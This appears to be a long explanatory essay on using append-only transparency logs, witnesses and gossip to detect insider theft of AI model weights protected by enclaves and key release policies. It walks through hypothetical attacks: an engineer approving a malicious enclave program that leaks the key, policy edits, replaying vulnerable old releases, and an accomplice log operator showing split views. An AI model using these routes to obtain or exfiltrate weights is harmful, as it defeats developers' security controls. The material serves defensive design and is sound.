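# Transparency logs for enclave software releases and key release policy changes

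## Model weights, enclaves and the people who decide which code is trusted

A transparency log is an append-only record whose readers can prove that nobody has altered or removed an entry. The best-known logs list the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. They had recorded more than ten billion certificates by the time *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, proposed a similar record for software that handles secrets on protected hardware. For an AI developer, the secret may be the model. The developer keeps the model encrypted, lets only approved programs decrypt it, and logs every approval and every change to the approval rules. The log is meant to detect or deter an insider (an employee, or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account) who approves a program in order to steal the model.

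The thief wants the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run it on their own computers, outside any limits the developer put on its use.

Model weights are easy to encrypt in storage but harder to protect while the model runs. Inference, the work of producing an answer from a trained model, needs full access to the weights in readable form, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) by Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They judged methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers too immature for inference at this scale. So on an ordinary server the weights sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and the company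 that supplies the machine can read anything in that memory, according to *Security Model*, a document from the AI developer Cohere. An employee with full control of the server can read it too.

An enclave, often called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated process or virtual machine whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. It also switches off the debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run. Models run mostly on graphics processors, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that the weights pass through those processors' memory too, so the protection has to extend to them. Some of these chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, can isolate and attest themselves. Pattern Labs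 and Anthropic design for an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

The RAND research report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks defences on five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to hold against state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation-states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends enclaves at those levels once they are available, provided that they resist physical attack and that the key to the weights originates and stays inside them. The code must also be fixed in advance, signed, and audited to establish that it does not leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer of models with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights even from itself, starting with the first training run.

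AI companies have so far moved faster to protect customers' data with the same technology. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of customers. The service keeps their prompts and the model's responses encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. OpenAI also runs automated safety checks called Private Safety Processing, from which its staff normally see only the category and severity of an alert. Both protect customers' content rather than weights. A developer might want one system for both because, if the weights are readable only inside the boundary that guards users' queries, a thief has to break the same protections to get either, as the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains. Anthropic's paper covers both uses, but *OpenPcc* (2026),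 which presents an open system for private inference, notes that the paper is a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

### How the key reaches the enclave

The developer encrypts the model weights, puts them in ordinary storage, and gives the key to a key service. The service releases the key only to enclaves that satisfy a key release policy, which includes a list of approved measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration an enclave starts with. Anyone can compute this short string from the program, and it changes if a single bit of the program changes. Engineers compute the measurement when they build the enclave program, and an administrator adds it to the list.

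Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design in which the rest happens each time an enclave starts:

1. A loader program on the host machine starts the enclave, and the hardware measures what it has actually loaded.
2. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights. They pass through the host, which sees only ciphertext.
3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs an attestation, a statement that an enclave with this measurement is running, and includes the public key in it.
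4. The enclave sends the attestation to the key service. In this exchange the key service is the relying party, the general name for whoever checks an attestation before handing over a secret. It verifies the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with the policy.
5. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the private half, so the host that carries the message cannot open it.
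6. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts the model.

Cloud companies already sell the components. In Microsoft's documented procedure for Azure, an attestation service checks the hardware's report and issues a signed token that is valid for eight hours. If the statements in the token satisfy the policy, the key service returns the key, encrypted to a public key in the same token. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the same sequence for models that one company supplies and another hosts, which lets the host run the service without being able to read the model.

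This procedure depends entirely on which programs are on the list, and an attestation cannot show whether a program should be there. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains that attestation can establish that the expected software is running, unmodified, on genuine hardware, but that a backdoor present in the software from the start is included in the measurement. The hardware will therefore also attest a program written to steal the weights.

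### Two ways to take the weights

Enclaves keep model weights from the people who run the machines, but the people who decide which code to approve can still obtain them in two ways.

An attacker can steal the weights by getting a malicious measurement approved. The enclave program has to decrypt the weights, so only the way its code is written stops it from leaking them. The attacker can also edit the key release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its key with a cloud provider's key service and loses control of an administrator account there. The intruder makes "a simple policy edit" to get permission to decrypt, then finds the encrypted weights in storage and reads them without running an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that anyone allowed to edit the policy can technically decrypt the weights, even if the policy is currently correct.

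Adding one measurement to a key release policy can be enough to expose the key to a model's weights. Suppose a developer has 2 TB of encrypted weights, about what a trillion parameters occupy at two bytes each. Its key release policy lists three approved measurements: the current release of its inference program, the previous release in case the current one fails, and a version for a second type of server. An engineer on the inference team wants to add a fourth, for a program that answers prompts exactly as the current release does but also writes the key into output that leaves the enclave, such as an error message that looks like routine gibberish.

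The engineer only has to take the encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long, rather than 2 TB of weights. The encrypted weights are in storage that the developer guards less closely, because they are useless without the key. If the engineer has already copied them, changing the key does not help, since the old key still decrypts the old copy. The fourth program only has to start once. The engineer, or an administrator who believes the release was a failed experiment, can then remove it from the policy, which leaves the same three measurements as before.

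Code authors are in a position to do this because they write the program whose measurement goes on the list. If a colleague has to review the change, the author can present it as a performance fix. Code authors may also be AI systems. OpenAI wrote in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that it designed its own inference chip "so AI could program it". Build engineers are also in a position to do this because they control the machines that turn source code into the program that runs, and a compromised build machine can insert code that no reviewer of the source would find. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an extremely fruitful target for this reason. The tools that engineers download to it add to the risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which utilities for building enclaves were downloaded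 over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them.

Policy administrators have the most direct route to the weights because they don't need a malicious program. They include anyone who can grant the right to edit the policy, which in a large cloud account may be more people than the developer thinks. Any of them can also help an attacker unintentionally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list social engineering, a compromised workstation and a leaked access token, along with recruiting an insider, as ways for an attacker to gain the same powers.

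Who holds those powers depends on who runs the key service and where. If a cloud provider runs it, the provider's staff may be able to get around the policy. If the developer runs its own, the cloud account is no longer involved, but the developer's administrators are in charge and the developer has to build a secure key service, which is difficult. The developer can also put the key service inside an enclave, as RAND's top two levels effectively require, but somebody still has to decide which measurements that enclave accepts. If the list of accepted measurements is part of the enclave's code, changing the policy requires releasing new code.

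The developer also can't simply freeze the policy, because engineers have to add a measurement whenever they patch the program and remove one whenever they retire a version. The example key in Microsoft's documentation has a policy marked as not immutable. If somebody finds a security flaw in the previous release, the second entry on the invented developer's list, and nobody removes that entry, an attacker can start the old release, which the key service still trusts, and use the flaw to get at the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. How often the list changes depends on the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think that a well-designed enclave program might not need frequent changes, while Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues observe that cloud services commonly update every week. With weekly updates, approvals are routine, and the engineer's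 fourth measurement would be added among about fifty others in a year.

A thief can sometimes steal model weights without a new software release or a change to the key release policy. Unless the developer trains the model inside an enclave, a readable copy of the weights exists before anyone encrypts them. A thief could also exploit an insecure backup or a hardware flaw. The case for logging applies to the risks that remain once the developer has dealt with these.

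### The argument for logging

Requiring two or three people to sign off on each change would make both acts harder, and could be combined with logging. But sign-off depends on the approvers noticing the problem when they review the change. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues doubt that reviewers can do so reliably, because serious vulnerabilities surface many years after release and urgent security patches cannot wait for everyone to finish reading. They accept that some bad code will get through. Under their proposal, every party that contributes code signs a statement about it and enters the statement in a public, append-only ledger, and a user's device will not connect to an enclave whose code has no such entry. They expect that few organisations will have the resources to audit the ledger, but that everybody will benefit from the audits that do happen. The entries can also identify both the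 developer who wrote a dangerous change and the manager who put it into a release. They argue that people will think twice about malicious behaviour if it leaves a permanent trace.

Their main example is a service that spies on its users, and the users' own devices do the checking. In weight theft, the relying party is instead the developer's key service, and the suspect is someone on the developer's staff, possibly someone who helps run that service. The argument that logging protects weights against insiders can still take much the same form, with five premises.

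1. **No enclave gets the key unless its measurement and the governing policy are logged.** The key service refuses the engineer's fourth program until its measurement is in the log, and refuses to act on an edited policy until the edit is there too.
2. **Everyone sees the same log.** The engineer cannot arrange for the key service to see a log that contains the fourth measurement while colleagues see one that does not.
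3. **An entry shows enough to tell a malicious change from an ordinary one.** Somebody who reads the fourth entry can find out, from the entry or from what it points to, that this program does something with the key that the other three do not.
4. **Somebody looks.** A person or a program reads new entries as a matter of course, and is neither the engineer nor under the engineer's control.
5. **They look soon enough, or the prospect of exposure deters.** Either the reader raises the alarm before the key service hands over the key, or the engineer, expecting to be identified afterwards, never submits the fourth measurement.

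If all five premises hold, an insider cannot use either act to take the weights without being stopped or knowingly accepting exposure. The fifth premise can be met by stopping the theft or by deterring it. To stop the theft, someone must finish reading the log entry before the key leaves the key service, which in the example could be minutes after the entry appears. Deterrence can work even if the entry is read months later, provided that it can be traced to the engineer and that the engineer cares about being found out.

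## How an append-only log proves that nothing was removed or altered

All five premises depend on an entry staying in the log once it is added. The engineer in the example can remove the fourth measurement from the key release policy after the theft, so a log helps only if nobody, including its operators, can remove an entry without readers noticing.

Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, designed an append-only log for the software updates of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. They use a definition from earlier formal work by Chase and Meiklejohn. The operator publishes a commitment, a short value that can represent exactly one list of entries. The list changes only when the operator appends something, which produces a new commitment. The operator can also prove efficiently that a given entry is in the list (an inclusion proof) and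 that a newer list contains the whole of an older one (a consistency proof). A checkpoint is the commitment and the size of the list, signed by the operator.

### Audit logs, signed lists and blockchains

Companies already log what their administrators do. Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, also supplies digests that let a customer check that nobody has altered the log files. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes audit trails for AI agents, objects that customers must trust Amazon as the operator, which doesn't work when the operator is a party to the dispute. If model weights are stolen, the dispute may well be with the people who run the developer's logging. An administrator who can delete rows from an ordinary database can delete the row that recorded the policy edit, and the remaining rows will look complete.

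The archive that distributes Debian's packages signs a list, called the release file, that covers every package by hash. A computer can use the signature to verify that the list came from the archive, but not that everyone else received the same list. Hof and Carle point out that an attacker who can sign may offer a manipulated package to a single victim, who has nothing to compare it with. A signed list also describes only the current state, as does the key release policy, which gives only the currently accepted measurements.

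A blockchain also keeps its history, but many computers have to agree on each addition, whereas a single operator appends to a transparency log and readers check the operator's work afterwards. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that keeping audit logs on a blockchain requires several participating machines and a delay until each block is final. A transparency log is simpler to run, but because it has a single operator, that operator can keep two logs and show them to different readers (a split view). The proofs below cannot expose a split view on their own.

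### A tree over eight entries

Suppose the invented developer logs each new program and each policy edit as a separate entry. After the engineer's move the log reads:

1. Release of the inference program's previous version
2. Policy edit adding its measurement
3. Release of the version for the second type of server
4. Policy edit adding its measurement
5. Release of the current version
6. Policy edit adding its measurement
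7. Release of the engineer's program
8. Policy edit adding its measurement

The operator arranges hashes of these entries in a Merkle tree, in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of the two nodes beneath it.

```
                     root
                /            \
            h1-4              h5-8
           /    \            /    \
        h1-2    h3-4      h5-6    h7-8
        /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
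       h1  h2  h3  h4    h5  h6  h7  h8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the hash of an entry as `H(0x00 || entry)` and the hash of a parent as `H(0x01 || left || right)`, where `||` joins byte strings end to end. Without the different first bytes, a dishonest operator could pass off the two joined hashes under a parent as an entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total, so six entries split into four and two.

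Changing one letter of entry 3 changes `h3`, `h3-4`, `h1-4` and the root. To keep the old root, the operator would need a different text with the same hash, which nobody can find if the hash function is sound. The root therefore identifies all eight entries and their order.

**The inclusion proof.** The key service wants to know whether entry 7 is in the log. It has the entry and a checkpoint with the root for eight entries. The operator sends three hashes, `h8`, `h5-6` and `h1-4`, and the key service works its way up:

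1. It hashes entry 7 to get `h7`.
2. It combines `h7` with the supplied `h8` to get `h7-8`.
3. It combines the supplied `h5-6` with `h7-8` to get `h5-8`.
4. It combines the supplied `h1-4` with `h5-8` to get a root, and compares that with the root in the checkpoint.

If the two match, entry 7 is in the log. The key service has not had to see any of the other entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million entries fit in a tree of 20 levels, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. The proof is then 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. At ten billion entries, it is 34 hashes, a little over a kilobyte. The hypothetical developer, with about fifty releases a year and two entries for each, would need seven hashes after the first year, and its whole log would be small enough for anyone to download and recalculate.

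**The consistency proof.** A colleague of the engineer kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries, now sees one for eight, and wants to know whether the first six are still the same. The operator sends `h5-6`, `h7-8` and `h1-4`. The colleague calculates the root of the six-entry log from `h1-4` and `h5-6`, and it has to match the old checkpoint. The colleague then calculates `h5-8` from `h5-6` and `h7-8`, and the root of the eight-entry log from `h1-4` and `h5-8`, which has to match the new checkpoint. Both calculations use the same `h1-4` and `h5-6`, so if the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, no value of `h1-4` would satisfy both checkpoints. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the height of the tree, which makes at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

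Suppose the engineer persuades the log's operator to replace entry 7 with a harmless one. The altered log is well formed and inclusion proofs for its entries work, but its root is different, and no consistency proof connects it to the checkpoint the operator signed earlier. Removing entries 7 and 8 also fails. Once the log grows back to eight entries with different content, there are two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots, and anyone who has both can show them to a third party as proof of tampering. The engineer can still remove the fourth measurement from the policy, but the log records that change as entry 9.

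Detecting the swap depends on somebody having kept an old checkpoint, because a reader who first sees the log afterwards will find nothing wrong with it. *Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) describes a log for code written in the Go programming language. In this design, every developer's computer stores the latest checkpoint it has seen in a place that the routine clean-up command leaves alone. If a later checkpoint is inconsistent with the stored one, the build fails with a prominent error.

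### A promise to include is weaker than a proof

Anyone can build a small tree around a false entry and supply a correct inclusion proof for it, so readers check proofs only against the root in a checkpoint. A checkpoint is usually a few lines of text giving the log's name, size and root hash, followed by the operator's signature.

That leaves a gap between when someone submits an entry and the next checkpoint that covers it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, has such a gap. Certificate authorities, the companies that browsers trust to vouch for who owns which site, issue these certificates. Ben Laurie of Google, one of the system's designers, explains in his *ACM Queue* article *Certificate Transparency* that the designers first wanted each certificate to carry an inclusion proof. But a log that must stay available runs on machines in several places,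 which have to agree on the order of entries before anyone can calculate a root. In an outage this could take hours or days, and the certificate authorities would not accept the wait.

The designers settled for having the log immediately return a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. Apple, which decides which logs its devices trust, limits this delay to 24 hours for logs of the original design.

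Operators can break such a promise. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describe an omission attack, in which a log signs the timestamp but never adds the certificate. Reading the log does not reveal the omission. Only someone who holds the timestamp and asks for the matching inclusion proof can detect it. None of the browsers they considered makes this check itself, partly because asking a log about a certificate tells the log's operator which site the user is visiting. Chrome instead sends timestamps from opted-in users to a monitor that Google runs. Honest operators miss the deadline too. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded their merge delay.

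For model weights, a promise to add an entry to the log within 24 hours would be close to useless, because the engineer's program could get the key within minutes and exit before the entry appeared. There is also much less reason to accept a promise here. The key service looks up only the developer's own programs, so there is no browsing history to protect, and an enclave that has to load terabytes of weights can wait a few seconds for proof that the entry is in the log.

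### From DigiNotar to Android

Certificate Transparency began with a 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. An intruder issued certificates for websites they did not own, and somebody used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Laurie writes that DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month, and that investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates. The full number may never be known, because DigiNotar did not have records of them all. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

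Google launched the first log in March 2013, and *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the specification, followed that June as RFC 6962. Each entry holds a certificate, or a preliminary version of it, with the chain of authorities that vouch for it, so the entry shows which site the certificate is for and who issued it. According to transparency.dev's *Our Story*, Chrome began to enforce logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple for those issued after 15 October that year.

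Laurie's article says nobody has to trust the log, because anyone can check it and prove misbehaviour. But RFC 9162, the second version of the specification, which he co-wrote, says clients have to treat a log as a trusted third party because it can show different clients inconsistent views. Treitz and Künnemann reached much the same conclusion by modelling the system with an automated prover. They know of no implementation that has adopted RFC 9162, so browsers still follow the 2013 version.

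Cox and Valsorda brought the idea to software with the Go checksum database. Go programs are built largely from other people's modules, and the database records a checksum for each version of each public module. Cox and Valsorda count a download as correct if it is the same code that everyone else gets, whoever wrote it and whatever it does. They never seriously considered the simplest design, a single trusted server that signs each version. An attacker who took over that server could sign a bad version and give it to one victim without easy detection. Requiring signatures from a majority of three or five organisations would have cost more without detecting an attack.

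Google used the same approach for its phones in Pixel Binary Transparency, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to October 2021. Google adds a log entry for each factory image, the complete system software for a phone, from the Pixel 6 onwards. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each entry contains a readable string that identifies the build and a digest of the data the phone uses to verify its software at startup. Publishing to the log is separate from signing, so a thief with only the signing key cannot add the entry.

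In 2026 Google extended logging to its own Android apps and to the system modules it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". Google commits to the rule that if an app with its signature was released after 1 May 2026 and is not in the log, Google did not mean to release it. The cases it has in mind include stolen keys and insider attacks, so this log is the closest of the four to the invented developer's problem. But "intent" is slightly too strong, because an entry shows only that somebody with the power to write to the log did so, and an insider may have that power.

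### Rekor and the move to tiles

Sigstore, an open-source project that helps developers sign software, runs a public log called Rekor. Each entry records the hash of a signed file, the signature, and the key or certificate that verifies it. If someone steals a developer's signing identity, every use of it leaves an entry in the log. Sigstore has run a public instance since early 2021, at first on a best-effort basis, and acknowledges that its maintainers sometimes had to reset the data during that period. The permanence of an append-only log therefore appears to depend on its operator's willingness to keep running it.

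The second version of Rekor became generally available in October 2025. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new log collects submissions into batches, waits a few seconds and returns an inclusion proof, whereas Certificate Transparency returns a promise. Version 2 accepts only two types of entry, one for files and one for signed statements about them. Sigstore planned to make it the default, but explained in 2026 that version 1 will remain the default for the foreseeable future, because version 2 would break some existing client programs and the coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography will break clients again. Version 2 runs in production for those who choose it. NVIDIA uses it for its AICR project, according to the company's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

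Rekor v2 is also a tile-based log. Older logs kept their entries in a live database and calculated an answer to each request. Aas, writing for Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that also runs logs, puts the cloud bill for its old logs at nearly seven figures a year. Readers repeatedly overloaded the database by trying to download everything, and the limits that operators set in response slowed the detection of bad certificates. A tile-based log publishes the tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes or entries each. Files cost little to store, any cache can serve copies, and readers build the proofs they need themselves.

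Let's Encrypt made its old-style logs read-only at the end of November 2025 and planned to shut them down at the end of February 2026. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, reported for the Chrome team that Chrome already accepted tile-based logs from three operators, and proposed dropping the rule that every certificate needs a timestamp from an old-style log. Google's log for Android apps also uses tiles of 256 items. The new certificate logs hold a submission until it has a place in the tree, which removes the long merge delay. Apple allows them a delay of one minute, compared with 24 hours for the old logs.

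### Records that are incomplete, false or unread

The operator of a log can prove that entry 7 is in it, but nobody can prove from the log alone that no program was left out. Completeness has to come from an enforced rule. According to DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, Chrome requires authorities to log every certificate by 15 June 2026, and DigiCert is including even its test certificates. *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement that Google is working on for the quantum-resistant web. An authority will sign one root for potentially millions of certificates, and the certificate a browser receives will be an inclusion proof, so a certificate cannot exist outside the tree. Google plans to open this to more authorities in the third quarter of 2027.

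The proofs also don't show whether an entry is true. Google promises to audit the code of a Pixel release before publishing the release to the log, and suggests that owners who find their image there can rely on the audit. Owners can verify that the image's digest is in the log, but they have to trust Google that the audit was done. If the engineer describes the fourth program as a performance fix, the tree will preserve that description even if it is false.

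Laurie stated the remaining condition: "Logs are useful only if someone is watching them". Hof and Carle describe an attack that follows every logging rule. A package's maintainer and the archive release a backdoored version 1.2.1 to the victim, then immediately release a clean version 1.3.0 to everybody else. Both versions stay in the log permanently, but the maintainer, who is best placed to notice the extra version, is part of the attack. The engineer who wrote entry 7 is likewise the person best placed to notice a problem with it, and can tell any colleague who asks that it was a failed experiment.

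## Making sure everyone sees the same log

Inclusion and consistency proofs each apply to a single log, so they don't show whether the key service and the engineer's colleagues are reading the same one.

Suppose the engineer has an accomplice who operates the log. The accomplice adds the engineer's program and the policy edit to the log that the key service reads, but not to the one that the developer's reviewers read. When the next routine patch comes out, the accomplice adds it to both.

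```
                 ┌─ 7 engineer's program, 8 edit adding it,
                 │  9 edit removing it, 10 patch ...          key service
entries 1 to 6 ──┤
                 └─ 7 patch, 8 edit adding it ...             reviewers
```

In this situation, called a split view, both logs pass every proof because entry 7 is in the key service's log and each log is a proper extension of its own earlier versions. The key service therefore releases the key to a program that no reviewer has had a chance to see.

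No consistency proof can connect the two logs, so the accomplice can't merge them later and has to maintain both, always showing each reader the same one. A single comparison, even a year later, would expose the split. But if the key service loses its last checkpoint when it restarts, the accomplice can restart it after the theft and give it the reviewers' log, leaving no honest party with a copy of the incriminating checkpoint. So the key service has to send its checkpoint to someone else before it releases the key.

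### Comparing checkpoints

Readers can expose a split view by showing one another the checkpoints they hold, a practice called gossip. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) reported almost no gossip in real use, because existing proposals needed changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many parties, or a blockchain. Browsers have no standard way to contact each other, as Treitz and Künnemann point out, and many are hard to reach because they are behind home routers or firewalls. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers collect the unencrypted checkpoints that pass through them. *Fortress* (2026) proposes gossiping through existing contacts, such as those between a software publisher and its users.

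This is much easier for the invented developer, which has one key service and a handful of reviewers who all belong to the same company. The key service can write every checkpoint it relies on to a channel that the reviewers read.

Anyone who sends a checkpoint to a monitor should send the log entry too. Treitz and Künnemann modelled gossip about website certificates and found that a monitor who receives only checkpoints can catch a dishonest log operator, but can't tell whether the certificate authority did anything wrong, because a checkpoint doesn't contain the hidden certificate. A dishonest log operator could also cause an alarm over a harmless certificate. When users handed over the certificates as well, the monitor could blame the right party. Similarly, the developer needs the entry to learn that the engineer's program got the key, and not only that the log operator cheated.

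Gossip works only if honest readers can reach each other, and it detects a split view only afterward. If a reviewer compares checkpoints an hour after the release, the engineer has already had the key for an hour. Someone who controls the key service's network can also withhold its messages, so reviewers would have to treat missing messages as an alarm.

### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with the last one it signed. If the key service requires witnesses' signatures before it accepts an inclusion proof, the witnesses will have checked consistency before the service releases the key. In CoSi (short for collective signing), an early version of this idea by Syta and colleagues, a large group of witnesses cooperates to produce one joint signature, which anyone can check without contacting the witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues simplified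 this by using witnesses that don't interact. The reader collects their signatures and decides how many are enough.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* now defines a common procedure for logs and witnesses. It comes from C2SP, a project that maintains shared cryptography specifications.

1. The log operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
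2. The witness checks the operator's signature, and checks that the old size matches its own record.
3. The witness verifies the consistency proof. If the two sizes are equal, the roots must be identical.
4. The witness stores the new checkpoint and only then returns its signature, with a timestamp.

A witness that has signed the key service's eight-entry log will therefore refuse to sign the reviewers' eight-entry log, because the roots differ.

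The accomplice could instead keep showing the reviewers the old six-entry checkpoint, with the genuine signatures it collected before the theft, which does not require a fork. Once the witnesses have signed a larger log, they will not sign the smaller one again, so the old checkpoint's signatures age, and reviewers can reject it when they are more than, say, a day old. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still lists the reviewers' side as unfinished. It notes that monitors may need more signatures than other readers, but does not specify how they should get them.

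#### How many signatures to require

Suppose there are n witnesses, and both the key service and the reviewers require signatures from k of them. The accomplice needs k signatures for each of the two logs, or 2k altogether. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must have signed both logs. An honest witness never signs both, so a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

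Showing the key service and the reviewers different logs takes at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses, where n is the number of witnesses and k is the number of required signatures. With five witnesses and three required signatures, that is one dishonest witness. Witnesses A and B honestly sign the key service's log, C and D honestly sign the reviewers' log, and E signs both. With four required signatures, it is three, because each log can have only one honest signer of its own and the other three witnesses must sign both logs. If the developer required only two signatures, two honest pairs could sign different logs, and the attack would need no dishonest witnesses.

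A higher threshold makes the log stall more often. The last column below is calculated assuming that each witness is reachable 99% of the time and that witnesses fail independently.

| Signatures required, of 5 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline | Time per year without enough signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 8.6 hours |
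| 5 | 5 | 0 | 18 days |

A dishonest witness can also refuse to sign. If one of the five does so and the developer requires four signatures, the other four all have to be reachable at once. If each is available 99% of the time, that fails for a total of about 14 days a year. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove more generally that if a system has to tolerate just under a third of its witnesses being dishonest, every honest witness has to be online all the time, which they consider unrealistic.

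Four of five looks like a good choice here. A stall delays only new approvals, because enclaves that are already running continue and the key service can check an old inclusion proof and its signatures offline. The invented developer needs about one approval a week, though a delayed one could be an urgent security patch. In normal operation the delay is tiny. In simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues, a checkpoint collected enough signatures in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in two of three settings, and in 3.1 seconds in the harshest, where a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the rest were online 90% of the time.

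A careless witness has to be counted as a dishonest one in this arithmetic. If a witness's software handles two requests at once, it can overwrite its record of a larger log with a smaller one, and the accomplice can then get it to sign a different continuation of the smaller log. The protocol therefore requires the witness to check each request against its record and store the new record in a single step.

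The arithmetic also assumes that the key service and the reviewers rely on the same witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that a split view is impossible between a client and a party holding a full copy of the log, but their proof requires both to consult the same set of witnesses. Niels (2022), writing on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs for signatures, explains that if the two sides trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each group a different log without anyone noticing. He also suggests that a log operator should have to commit to a checkpoint before learning which witness is asking for it. In the C2SP procedure, the operator contacts the witnesses, so it knows which one it is dealing with.

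#### Who runs witnesses today

Sigsum built witness signatures into its log design from the start, and its log server has since adopted the common protocol. Several organisations run witnesses that use this protocol, but many of these are not meant for production use. In spring 2026, Google's TrustFabric team, which also builds Google's certificate logs, had development and staging witnesses and was still preparing its production one. IPng Networks, a network operator, runs testing and staging witnesses and plans to support them until the end of 2029. Geomys, a company that maintains open-source cryptography software, runs a staging witness that "has decent odds of encountering bugs", according to *The Navigli Staging Witness*, and nobody is paged if it goes down. Geomys also runs *Witness Uptime Monitoring*, which measures only availability, by testing whether a witness answers with a fresh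 signature. A shared website, witness-network.org, keeps lists of logs so that a log operator can apply once and reach several witnesses.

ArmoredWitness is a network of small dedicated devices. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world keep 15 of them. But the TrustFabric team stands behind all 15, so they form a single "reputational unit". If an attacker can compromise the firmware or the team that maintains it, the devices count as closer to one witness than to 15.

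A developer that wanted four of five independent, dependable witnesses for its weights would probably have to recruit some of them itself. Witnessing takes little work because a witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint of each log. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that other log operators could do it. An auditor or a government institute could too. Witnesses don't evaluate the content of log entries, so they don't need to know anything about enclaves.

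### A log run by another company, or a blockchain

The developer can also have another company run the log, as Cloudflare does for WhatsApp. The engineer then needs an accomplice at that company, who is harder to find than one at the developer. But the developer and its reviewers have to trust the outside company not to show different logs to different people, and the arrangement itself gives them no way to detect this. *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing* (Sachde, 2024) notes that a certificate log run by WoSign lost its trusted status over misbehaviour that was discovered a year after it happened. An outside operator is therefore useful mainly in combination with witnesses or gossip.

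In *Contour* (2017), a publisher commits its log of software to a public blockchain, which has no single operator, so readers don't need to gossip. If the accomplice commits two different logs, the reviewers can find both on the chain. To hide one, the accomplice has to cut a reader off from the real chain and supply a false one. *Contour* concludes that this makes an undetected split view significantly more expensive.

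The developer then has to trust that no one controls enough of the blockchain to rewrite it, and that the key service can reach the real chain. The second is hard to ensure when the key service runs inside an enclave, because all its network traffic passes through an untrusted host, which can withhold recent blocks. If the key service gets the chain's state from a commercial gateway, it has to trust the gateway much as it would trust a log operator. Waiting for a block to become final can also take a long time, since Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and cautious readers wait for several.

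### Logs inside enclaves

Another option is to run the log software in an enclave to prevent the operator from misusing the log. Sachde describes a simple version on Google's cloud, where a key service holds the log's signing key and lets only attested, published log software use it. Since that software only appends to the log, the operator would have to collude with the cloud provider and the chip maker to sign a second log.

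Sachde points out that the log software may contain a backdoor and that the operator still controls the database. A backdoor is less likely to help the operator if different people write the software. But the accomplice could still submit entry 7, collect the signed proof for the key service, restore yesterday's copy of the database and continue the log without entry 7. The log's signing key is also only as safe as the policy on it, so the operator has to publish the cloud's record of changes to that policy.

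Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) guards against a log being rolled back to an old copy by running it on several machines, each in its own enclave. The machines keep the signing key and the latest state in protected memory. An entry counts only when a majority of the machines have it, so a machine that restarts from an old disk finds that the others are ahead of it. A new machine must attest itself to the group before it gets the keys.

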